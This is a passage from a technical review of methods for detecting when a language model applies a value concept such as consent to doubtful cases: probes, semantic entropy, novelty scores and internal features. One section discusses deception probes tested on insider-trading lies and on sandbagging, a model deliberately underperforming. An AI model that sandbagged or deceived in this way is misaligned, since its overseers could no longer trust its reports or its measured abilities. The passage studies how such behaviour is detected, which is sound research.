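Here *w*·*h* is the weighted sum of the activations *h*, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability, so σ(0) = 0.5, σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−2) = 0.12. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) uses a probe of this form to predict whether a model's answer is right. In that paper, *h* is a weighted average of the activations at all layers, and training the probe also sets the layer weights.

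Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce a loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Most researchers also add a penalty for large weights. If a straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly, doubling *w* and *b* leaves every classification the same but reduces the loss. Without a penalty, the weights would keep growing and every probability would move towards 0 or 1. The probe's confidence, measured by the distance between *p* and one half, therefore depends partly on how strong a penalty the researcher chose.

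The probe gives 0.5 where *w*·*h* + *b* = 0, the boundary between the classes. The proposal is to treat cases near this boundary as ones the concept no longer fits. This is reasonable for a case with some features of consent and some of refusal, such as a patient who nods but pulls her arm away, because these features push the sum in opposite directions.

### Certainty far from the examples

Suppose a model has only two activations, and the probe has *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0. An ordinary case of consent at (1, 0.2) gets σ(1) = 0.73, and a bizarre case at (4, 9) gets σ(4) = 0.98. The bizarre case is strange mainly in its second activation, which the probe gives no weight. On the first activation it looks like a stronger example of consent, so the probe's confidence is higher than for the ordinary case.

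With any linear probe, distance from the training examples does not in itself move the probability towards one half. If we start at a training example and move steadily in one direction, *w*·*h* + *b* changes at a constant rate. The probability may pass through one half if we cross the boundary, but it then approaches 0 or 1. If we move parallel to the boundary, the probability does not change.

Real probes have many directions with zero weight. With the usual penalty on squared weights, the fitted *w* is a weighted sum of the training activations, so it gives no weight to a direction that is absent from all of them. A probe trained on 500 examples with 4,096 activations each has at least 3,596 independent directions like this. If the model represents what is new about digital replicas along one of these directions, the probe cannot respond to it.

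A probability near one half is also ambiguous. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with olives. About 60 per cent of people say that an olive is a fruit. People know what olives are, but the category "fruit" is fuzzy. If we show someone an olive in a martini glass, say that it is a "blicket", and ask whether an olive on a tree is a blicket too, they might also be 60 per cent sure, but because they have seen too few examples. More examples would help with "blicket" but not with "fruit", and we cannot tell from *p* alone which problem we have.

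### Hallucination detectors on new data

Most tests of probes outside their training data concern factual errors, because factual claims can be checked against known answers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied material. People had checked these texts for unsupported statements. The paper then tested the detectors on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The AUROCs for Llama-2 7B were as follows.

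| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA (a trained classifier on activations) | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP (uses the model's attention to the source) | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 |

RAGTruth's mix of tasks helps to explain the collapse. Annotators found hallucinations in 86 per cent of the texts written from structured data, 52 per cent of the answers to questions and 46 per cent of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every text written from structured data and nothing else. It got an AUROC of 0.71, close to ReDeEP's 0.73, without using the text's content. On the structured-data task alone, ReDeEP scored only 0.40. The prompts for that task contain data formatted as JSON, and a linear probe could detect this formatting perfectly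 from the activations.

A probe for consent could go wrong in the same way. If most of the non-consensual examples came from crime reports and most of the consensual ones from hospital leaflets, the probe could score well by recognising crime reports.

However, AUROC measures only ranking, so a score of 0.51 does not show whether the probabilities moved towards one half, as the proposal requires, or stayed near 0 and 1. Kyriakou and colleagues also measured calibration, using a probe trained on a model's answers to factual questions in French. For Qwen3 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 in both French and Spanish, but the average gap between its predicted probability and the actual rate of correct answers grew from 12 percentage points in French to 20 in Spanish. A rule such as "stop if *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6" depends on the probabilities themselves, so it can fail even when AUROC does not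 fall.

Probes are not always overconfident on new data. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports on probes for models that grade other models' answers. On an unfamiliar and difficult benchmark, these probes gave better-calibrated confidence estimates than the two alternatives, which were asking the model for its confidence and comparing its repeated answers. The probes gave high confidence to fewer cases than the alternatives did, and their high-confidence judgments were right more often.

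### From trivia to mathematics

Some signals do carry over to new subjects. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer a question correctly. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question and averaged them separately for the questions the model later got right and those it got wrong. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, then scored new questions by the position of their activations along it.

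This direction came from general trivia questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six models, it had an AUROC of 0.83 on other trivia questions, 0.88 on which country a city is in, 0.77 on Olympic medals, 0.71 on birth years and 0.84 on sums such as 5 plus 2. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, it scored 0.50, which is chance. None of the six models scored above 0.60 on GSM8K.

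The researchers also trained classifiers on a numerical summary of each question's text, produced by a separate model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best of these classifiers scored higher than the direction on trivia (0.85 against 0.80) but lower on birth years (0.63 against 0.72). The direction therefore seems to carry some information about Llama's own knowledge, beyond the topic of the question.

Other studies find a similar boundary. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence probes work reasonably well on new datasets from the same domain, but not consistently when moved from facts to mathematics. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that truthfulness probes trained on different tasks transfer better when their weights overlap more. If two probes have perpendicular weights, a case's score can move far towards "true" on one without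 changing on the other.

A probe can also rank true and false statements the wrong way round more often than not. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements, where chance is 0.5. We cannot tell from a probe's performance on ordinary cases whether applying "consent" to digital replicas could be like going from trivia to cities or from trivia to word problems.

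### How much of the signal is the model's own confidence?

The probability a language model assigns to the next token is already a measure of its confidence, so a probe that only repeats this would add little. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested how much more a probe can detect. He trained linear probes to predict how badly a model would predict each next token of Wikipedia text, and measured the correlation that remained after controlling for the model's highest output probability and the overall size of its activations.

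For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.29. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60 per cent of the raw signal, ranging from 44 to 76 per cent. The remaining signal was sometimes useful. On question-answering tasks, a probe trained only on Wikipedia text and limited to flagging a fifth of the cases caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence missed.

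In some models, probes found almost no signal. The Pythia models are useful for studying this because their developers trained them on nearly the same data in nearly the same way. Two Pythia designs, both with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, had remaining correlations of about 0.10, while six others had between 0.21 and 0.38. Carmichael found that the correlation in one of the two weak designs fell from 0.31 early in training to 0.11 by the end, even though the model kept getting better at predicting text. Using more complex probes and probing other layers did not recover the signal.

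A model may give a high probability to a sentence that stretches a concept, such as the one about consent from Pelkey's family, and a probe that mostly tracks output confidence would not flag it. Carmichael studied errors in predicting tokens, so the 60 per cent figure does not apply directly to a probe for consent, but his control would be worth repeating. Llama 3.1 8B was among the models with almost no remaining signal, at 0.09, yet Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia from the same model. They compared their direction with the confidence that models state in words, but not with token probabilities, so some of its success may come from output confidence.

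### Probes for harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied harm, which is closer to our subject than trivia is. They trained support vector machines on last-layer activations to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. These classifiers also draw a boundary between two classes but do not normally give probabilities. On new examples from the same datasets, they were at least 98.8 per cent accurate for all seven models tested this way.

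Accuracy on harmful requests from other datasets fell to between 0 and 43 per cent. With Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained on one set of forbidden questions classified only 0.5 per cent of the requests in HarmBench, another dataset, as harmful. A probe whose scores were close to the boundary might have got about half of them right by chance. The paper does not report how far this probe's scores were from the boundary.

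Wang, Wei and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by having GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". One classifier for Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified only 21 per cent of the rewritten requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests in a different style, the classifier got 96 per cent right. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of a set of safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

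The requests about bread and Python are clear cases, but the classifiers often got them wrong. The training data made this likely, because the harmless examples were general instructions and questions, with few requests that looked dangerous but were not. The classifiers could therefore separate harmful and harmless requests by their phrasing, without learning about harm.

### More varied training data

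One remedy is to train probes on more kinds of case. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trains a single truthfulness probe on many datasets and finds that 800 examples from each are enough. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on every domain did well on all of them, including the kinds of lying on which narrower probes had failed. So a single direction does work across all the domains, and the narrower probes had not captured it.

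That probe was trained on data from every domain on which it was tested, though. A better test for our purpose is to leave a whole dataset out of training. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) did this in *Latent Undertow*, using 29 datasets of harmless and malicious messages. The malicious ones included scams, harmful requests and attempts to hijack a model. When the training and test messages came from the same datasets, their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. When they held out one dataset at a time, the average AUROCs for five types of probe were between 0.81 and 0.92, and the results depended heavily on which dataset they left out.

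These results are much better than those of Wang, Wei and colleagues, although the two studies used different measures. Varied data seems to help with at least one concept close to a value. Neither study tested whether the probe became less certain about requests that people disagree about.

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to factual errors. The researchers trained probes on seven sets of short questions and used them to check claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The probes were roughly as good as methods that need several sampled answers, but on some subjects they fell close to chance. The researchers also compared 19 kinds of input. Raw activations did very well on familiar data but lost much of their advantage on new data. Compact summaries, such as how much the activations vary within the model, held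 up better there. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

### Keeping the components that transfer

A researcher can limit what the probe uses instead of collecting more data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios. They tested it on lies about insider trading and on sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly at a task. Without such a limit, the probe had AUROCs of 0.71 on insider-trading reports and 0.61 on sandbagging.

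The researchers took the top 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched for a small subset that would make the probe work on the new data. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.93 for the insider-trading reports and 0.83 for sandbagging. The probe still learned its weights from the role-playing scenarios alone, but the search used labelled examples from the new datasets, which nobody would have for a truly new case.

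So they tried choosing the components without those labels. For each one, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring training examples, described the difference, and rated how well it was likely to carry over to other settings. A probe using the 19 best-rated components scored 0.88 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.66 on sandbagging. Keeping the components that the original probe relied on most was no better than using the full activations.

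In a probe for consent, this method might keep a component for giving permission and drop one for hospitals. That would help the probe classify ordinary cases in unfamiliar settings, such as the refusal on the kelp barge. It might not reveal doubtful cases, though, because a component that transfers well may also produce a confident answer about the dead mother's chatbot. Yoo and Skapars studied a morally important concept, deception, but they removed every response whose label was ambiguous. We would want to test the probe on those responses to see whether its confidence fell.

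### Disagreement among several probes

Several probes can fit the same examples equally well and still disagree on other inputs. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), both with *b* = 0. They assign the ordinary case at (1, 0.2) probabilities of 0.75 and 0.71, but they assign the bizarre case at (4, 9) probabilities of 0.9998 and 0.38. The model could treat a large gap like this as a signal to stop, even though the first probe alone gives a probability close to 1.

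It is hard to train probes that differ in the right places. Bootstrapping, a common method, trains each probe on a different random sample of the same examples. But if a direction is absent from all the examples, it is absent from every sample, so every probe will ignore it and the probes will agree about the bizarre case.

Wang, Ku and colleagues found a related problem in sets of 100 bootstrapped probes trained to recognise colours in images. They made half of the positive labels wrong at random, so the right probability for those cases was 0.5. With eight or more examples, the probes still gave probabilities near 0 or 1. They appeared more certain with only two examples than with more, which the researchers call being "confidently ignorant".

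Their alternative, a Gaussian process probe, starts with a broad range of possible classifiers and narrows it only where it has evidence, so the range stays wide far from the examples. The probe reports a probability and a separate score for how much evidence it has, where higher means more. In the olive example, it gave a 57 per cent probability that an olive is a fruit, with an evidence score of 2.3. For "blicket" it gave 91 per cent, with a score of 0.49. The second probability is higher, but little evidence supports it.

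A detector of stretched concepts needs to make this distinction, at least between fuzzy categories and missing examples. But Wang, Ku and colleagues tested their method only on images, and their out-of-distribution inputs were random noise, which is far easier to spot than an unusual case of consent. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) applies a related Bayesian approach to language models. This approach beat a baseline that uses output probability, but so did simpler versions without the Bayesian part, so the gain may come from using the activations. The experiments also concern correct answers rather than values.

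### Adding a novelty score

The last remedy is to trust the probe only when the input is close to its training examples. Suppose the examples in our two-activation model have a mean of 0 on both activations, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and the activations vary independently. The ordinary case at (1, 0.2) then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.1, and the bizarre case at (4, 9) has one of 18.4. If we lowered the probe's threshold to 0.7 but also required a distance below 3, the rule would let the ordinary case through and still stop the bizarre one.

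A Gaussian process probe does something similar in one step. Wang, Ku and colleagues point out that part of its uncertainty formula closely resembles Mahalanobis distance. Srey and colleagues found that combining activations with output probabilities reliably improved the detection of factual errors on familiar data, which suggests that different kinds of signal can be complementary. The best evidence for something closer to values is the modest gain that Feng and colleagues found when they added novelty measures, though they added them to a guard model, not a probe.

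Even together, the two signals could miss the case where someone clicks to accept terms they haven't read, because a probe trained on many such clicks labeled "consent" would confidently classify this one as consent.

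## What does disagreement among sampled answers measure?

A language model normally samples each token from the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Sampling consistency uses this variation as a signal. If we ask a model ten times whether the late mother consented to the publication of her diaries, and it says yes five times and no five times, its concept of consent may not settle the case. We can run this check without a reference set or labelled examples.

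But sampled answers also vary when the model doesn't know a fact or when a question has several good answers. Researchers designed the main measures of disagreement to catch false statements and mostly tested them on questions with one right answer.

### Computing semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it in three steps. We first sample several answers, usually ten. We then group them by meaning, using a second model that judges whether one sentence implies another. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "She did not consent" and "No, she didn't" do. Finally, we compute the entropy of the groups,

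−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is ln 2, or about 0.69, and a split of nine to one gives 0.33. Ten different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30. When the model's probabilities are available, we can also weight each answer by its probability.

If a model would give some reading of consent one time in twenty, that reading will be absent from ten samples about 60 per cent of the time. McCabe and colleagues found that ten samples usually give a lower entropy than a hundred. Their correction draws on a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If ten answers contain four meanings, and two of those appear only once, the formula gives an estimate of 4 × 10 ÷ (10 − 2) = 5 meanings in all.

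The grouping step can also make the entropy too high. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not the reverse, so semantic entropy counts them as different meanings. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) transfers the weight of a general answer to the more specific answers that imply it, then raises the score if the remaining answers contradict one another. On factual questions, this improved AUROC by up to 7.1 per cent over semantic entropy.

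Answers to questions about values can also differ without contradicting each other. "No, because she was dead" and "No, because a chatbot cannot speak for her" have different meanings but give the same verdict, that she did not consent. A model that gives a different reason each time could have high semantic entropy without changing its verdict. Asking for the verdict alone would keep the varying reasons from raising the entropy.

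### Versions that use activations

Two methods from 2024 use the model's activations to measure disagreement. EigenScore, which Chao Chen and colleagues proposed in *INSIDE*, takes the activations from a middle layer at the last token of each sampled answer, without grouping the answers by meaning. It uses them to build a covariance matrix with one row and one column per answer. The eigenvalues of this matrix show how many independent directions the answers spread in, and how far. EigenScore adds a small constant to each eigenvalue so that none is zero, then averages their logarithms. With a constant of 0.001, a direction with no spread contributes ln 0.001, or −6.9, and a direction with an eigenvalue of 1 contributes about 0. Answers with nearly identical activations therefore get a very low score.

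Semantic entropy probes, from Jannik Kossen and colleagues, need repeated samples only during training. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) applies them to code. For each training prompt, the researchers sampled several programs, grouped the ones that behaved alike, computed the entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained probes to predict that label from one list of activations, taken either just before the program began or near its end. Once trained, a probe needs only a single pass through the model to make its estimate. Before the model had written any answers about the mother's diaries, we might be able to use such a probe to predict that they would disagree.

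*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) used the same kind of labels for a model that searches the web. In that setting, high entropy may reflect conflicting search results as well as the model's own uncertainty. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict disagreement among answers, whatever the cause, so it has the same limits as semantic entropy.

Both methods have several successors. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) needs only one answer, because it adds up the probabilities of next tokens with similar meanings. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) turns the groups of answers into options in a multiple-choice question and uses the probability that the model gives to each option. It remains competitive with as few as two extra samples. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the probabilities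 with logits, the raw scores from which a model computes them. This raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on factual questions in English and Chinese.

### Why entropy tracks error when one answer is right

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, but a safeguard against false statements requires an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, worked out when variation in the answers is a good guide to the likelihood of error.

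Write p for the model's probabilities over the possible meanings and p* for the true distribution of answers. If a question has one right answer, p* gives it a probability of 1. If three answers are equally good, p* gives each one third. Tomov and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy −Σ p* ln p, which is large when the model gives low probabilities to good answers. It splits into two parts:

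total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

The aleatoric part is H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution, which is zero if only one answer is right. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p*‖p) = Σ p* ln(p*/p), which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

When a question has only one right answer, the ignorance reduces to −ln p(right answer), so high entropy guarantees a substantial error. For example, if a model splits its answers evenly between two meanings, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.5, so the ignorance is at least 0.69.

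Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confident and wrong, but a model that does well on average cannot be confidently wrong often. If a model gives 95 per cent of its probability to a wrong answer, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.05, and the model's ignorance on that question is at least 3.0. If its average ignorance over all questions is 0.3, this can happen on at most one question in ten.

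### Ignorance and ambiguity can look the same

Neither guarantee holds when a question has several good answers. Suppose a model answers A half the time and B half the time. If A and B are equally good, H(p*) is 0.69 and the model's ignorance is 0. If B is the only right answer, H(p*) is 0 and the ignorance is 0.69. The model's answers are the same in both cases, and the total is 0.69 in both.

Tomov and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For any distribution p over *K* possible answers, the true distribution might be p itself, in which case the ignorance is zero. Or the only right answer might be the one with the lowest probability under p. That probability is at most 1/*K*, so the ignorance is at least ln *K*. Any score computed from p alone has the same value in both cases, so we cannot use it to distinguish them. More samples would only improve our estimate of p.

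The proof may help explain why researchers label the same quantity differently. Ma and colleagues say that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, while Dong and colleagues treat measures in this family as estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

### The test on ambiguous questions

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took two existing collections, reworded each question to ask for a single answer, and counted how often each correct answer appeared with the question's main keyword in English Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives a true distribution of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

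They sampled 30 answers per question from versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, with and without training to follow instructions. They also trained linear probes to predict the model's ignorance from its activations at the end of the question. A third method measured disagreement among the three models. The score is the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by the model's ignorance, so it can be interpreted like an AUROC. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, a set of questions with single answers.

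| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probes | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the methods tended to rate a model's ignorance as higher when it was lower. A model that has learned several good answers to a question should vary its answers, so low entropy on these questions is a sign that it has missed some.

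Wikipedia counts are a debatable standard for the right distribution. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always correct, but the study's method gives it an ignorance of about 2.2. This seems harsh for the fire triangle. It would be more reasonable for consent, where a model that always applies one side's reading leaves out something that matters. But we can't judge how much weight a view deserves by how often it appears in an encyclopedia.

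The low scores don't show that these signals are useless for finding stretched concepts. Tomov and colleagues tested whether the signals detect ignorance, whereas we want to detect ambiguity. They showed that the two are confounded in a model's answers, but not that ambiguity leaves no trace in the answers or the activations. They did not train a probe to predict H(p*), and the low scores of the probes they did train are weak evidence about how well one would work. The next section covers tests against labels of ambiguity.

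One of their additional results is mildly encouraging. As Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Small models often guessed because they didn't know the answers, so their entropy reflected ignorance. Larger models came closer to the true distributions, so more of their remaining entropy presumably came from the questions themselves.

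We can also reduce the confounding by supplying the relevant facts in the question. The question about the man who clicks "I agree" includes nearly all of them, so if a model's verdicts on it split evenly, doubt about the concept is a better explanation than missing facts. The question about Christopher Pelkey's avatar is less suitable, because the model may also be unsure what Pelkey wanted.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

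Semantic entropy has the opposite problem when a model repeats the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer self-consistent if it is the model's most likely answer and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning. They compared these errors with ordinary ones in four models answering trivia and science questions.

| Method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
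|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because their entropy is about zero, while some correct answers vary a little and so look more doubtful. The probes did better because they learned from answers marked right or wrong, and the activations contained some information that the repeated answers did not. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

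In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Reasoning before answering may also make errors more uniform. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights. With reasoning on, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question matched was higher in all ten comparisons, rising for example from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems. The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned, so the overall effect on voting among answers was small.

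When every sampled answer agrees, the logits can still help somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. On such questions, Ma and colleagues' logit-based measure had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, whereas semantic entropy was always zero and could do no better than chance. A second model helps more, as the table shows, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

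For a value concept, the equivalent failure is unanimous agreement on one side of a dispute. If a model's ten sampled answers all state that the man who clicked "I agree" consented, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for the signed form at the hospital. Factual mistakes can be peculiar to one model, but a second model may not help here, because two models trained on the same contracts and court rulings could easily apply the concept of consent in the same way.

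Entropy alone can also miss a good answer, because a model that replies "People disagree about whether this counts as consent" every time has an entropy of zero. A safeguard therefore has to check the content of the answers as well as count their distinct meanings, or force the model to choose between yes and no.

### Are these measures only clustering?

*Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most uncertainty measures for language models are unsupervised clustering. The measures sort a model's outputs or internal states into groups without checking the groups against the world. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Australia wrongly answers "Sydney" three times, and the measure indicates high confidence because the answers agree.

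They also object that the measures depend on arbitrary settings, such as the number of samples, and give conflicting results. On a set of science questions, they compared the 10% that were most uncertain by semantic entropy with the 10% picked out by P(true), the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being true. At the overlap they found, two lists of 100 questions would have only about 15 in common.

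One reply the paper considers is that consistency is a good enough guide to correctness, since these measures have high AUROCs on standard tests. Chen and colleagues answer that such averages hide confident errors, which are the most dangerous ones. The theorems of Tomov and colleagues are better support for relying on consistency than the test scores are, because they explain why agreement should track correctness when there is one right answer. But the guarantee for low entropy depends on the model doing well on average and is weak on hard questions. This may be why Ma and colleagues found datasets where nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

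Another reply is that a measure of uncertainty should reflect what the model believes, so if the model is sure of something false, the fault is in the model and not the measure. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction but say that a measure that fails to flag a confident falsehood is no use as a safeguard. The reply is stronger for our purpose than for theirs, because we want to know whether the model's own concept of consent covers a case, and measuring what the model believes is a reasonable place to start.

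The hardest objection for values is that many questions have no single true answer. Chen and colleagues respond that, where the stakes are high, the underlying claims are still true or false, such as whether a cited court case exists or a dose of a medicine is toxic. That is right about doses, but we can't determine from such facts alone whether next of kin may consent for the dead. Their general remedy, training and testing the measures against outside labels, could still work. The label would be whether informed people disagree about a case, which a researcher can find out by asking them.

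### Does post-training narrow answers about values?

After a language model learns to predict text, developers give it further training, called post-training, to make it helpful and safe. This can make its answers more alike. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of the models trained to follow instructions fell to zero on most questions, even ambiguous ones. These models were also further from the true distributions than the versions without this training.

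One common training method rewards a model for answers that people prefer, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the formula for the best possible result, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r*). Here *r* is the answer's reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. This can turn a small preference among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. Suppose two views of consent start at 50 per cent each, and raters slightly prefer one, giving it a reward 0.1 higher. With β = 10, the preferred view rises to 73 per cent. With β = 50, it rises to over 99 per cent, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.04.

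In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of amplification with survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained three models on eleven mixtures of the two groups' opinions, from all of one to all of the other. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the more common side by more than its share of the data. The effect was smaller on other questions. Letting the models reason before answering brought their preferences close to the mixture in the data, so reasoning does not always make answers more one-sided.

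A less varied set of answers may still contain a disagreement. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from different versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have published every stage of its training. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, answers from the version trained to reason were 78 per cent less diverse in meaning than those from the original, measured by the distance between numerical summaries of the answers. Yet a model that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another still detected many contradictions among them. In the ordinary instruction-following version, contradictions declined along with diversity.

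Switching off the model's reasoning did not bring the lost diversity back, so Karouzos and colleagues concluded that the loss was in the model's weights. They could not tell whether the remaining contradictions reflected several real positions or mere incoherence. Either way, the choice of measure matters, because semantic entropy would count "She consented" and "She did not consent" as two meanings, while a distance measure might rate them as nearly identical.

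If post-training only changed which view a model states, its activations might still represent the other one. Dierking and colleagues provide some evidence on this from training GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of six cultural divides, such as individualism against collectivism, using everyday decisions with two reasonable options. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including ones about work and family, which the training did not cover. With more training, they also became worse at following an instruction to take the other side, and at recognising which of the two options expressed it.

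This training was deliberately one-sided, whereas a commercial chatbot's post-training has a mixture of aims. Even so, the loss of recognition is a concern for detectors that read activations, because a model that cannot identify which option expresses a view may no longer represent the difference clearly. Further training on recognition alone partly reversed the damage, restoring much of the models' ability to take the other side when asked, while their default answers stayed mostly the same. Sampled answers from a model in that state would still nearly all agree on a contested question, so sampling would miss the dispute, but a probe might detect it.

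## Does a model mark, inside itself, that a subject is unknown or a question ambiguous?

Researchers calculate novelty scores, semantic entropy and a probe's confidence from outside a model, and the model may not use them. But language models also contain internal features that affect whether they answer a question or decline. If one of these features responded to a doubtful use of "consent", a safeguard could read it directly, without a reference set or repeated samples.

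The best-studied features of this kind respond to whether the model recognises a name. Others seem to respond to questions that leave out a detail such as a date or a place. We need to know how close either kind comes to detecting a disputed value.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted each one as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

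They then used sparse autoencoders to turn the activations at the last token of each name into features. For each feature and type of name, they calculated a separation score, which is the difference between how often the feature was active on unknown names and on known ones. A feature active on 90 per cent of unknown players and 5 per cent of known ones, for example, has a score of 0.85 for players. To find features that work for every type of name, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types.

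The best features were in the middle layers and detected small changes to names and titles. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

A probe could find the same distinction even if the model never used it, so Ferrando and colleagues changed the features and checked how the answers changed. They asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-name feature to the activations, the model refused nearly every question, and it also refused to answer one about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write to that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly but led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were similar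 but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had learned only to predict text. Their features also controlled refusals in the chat model, so chat training seems to have reused a distinction the base model had already learned. This is encouraging for the search for value-relevant ambiguity, because a model may have learned similar distinctions from reading arguments about consent, even if nobody trained it to act on those distinctions.

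### How recognition switches off a refusal

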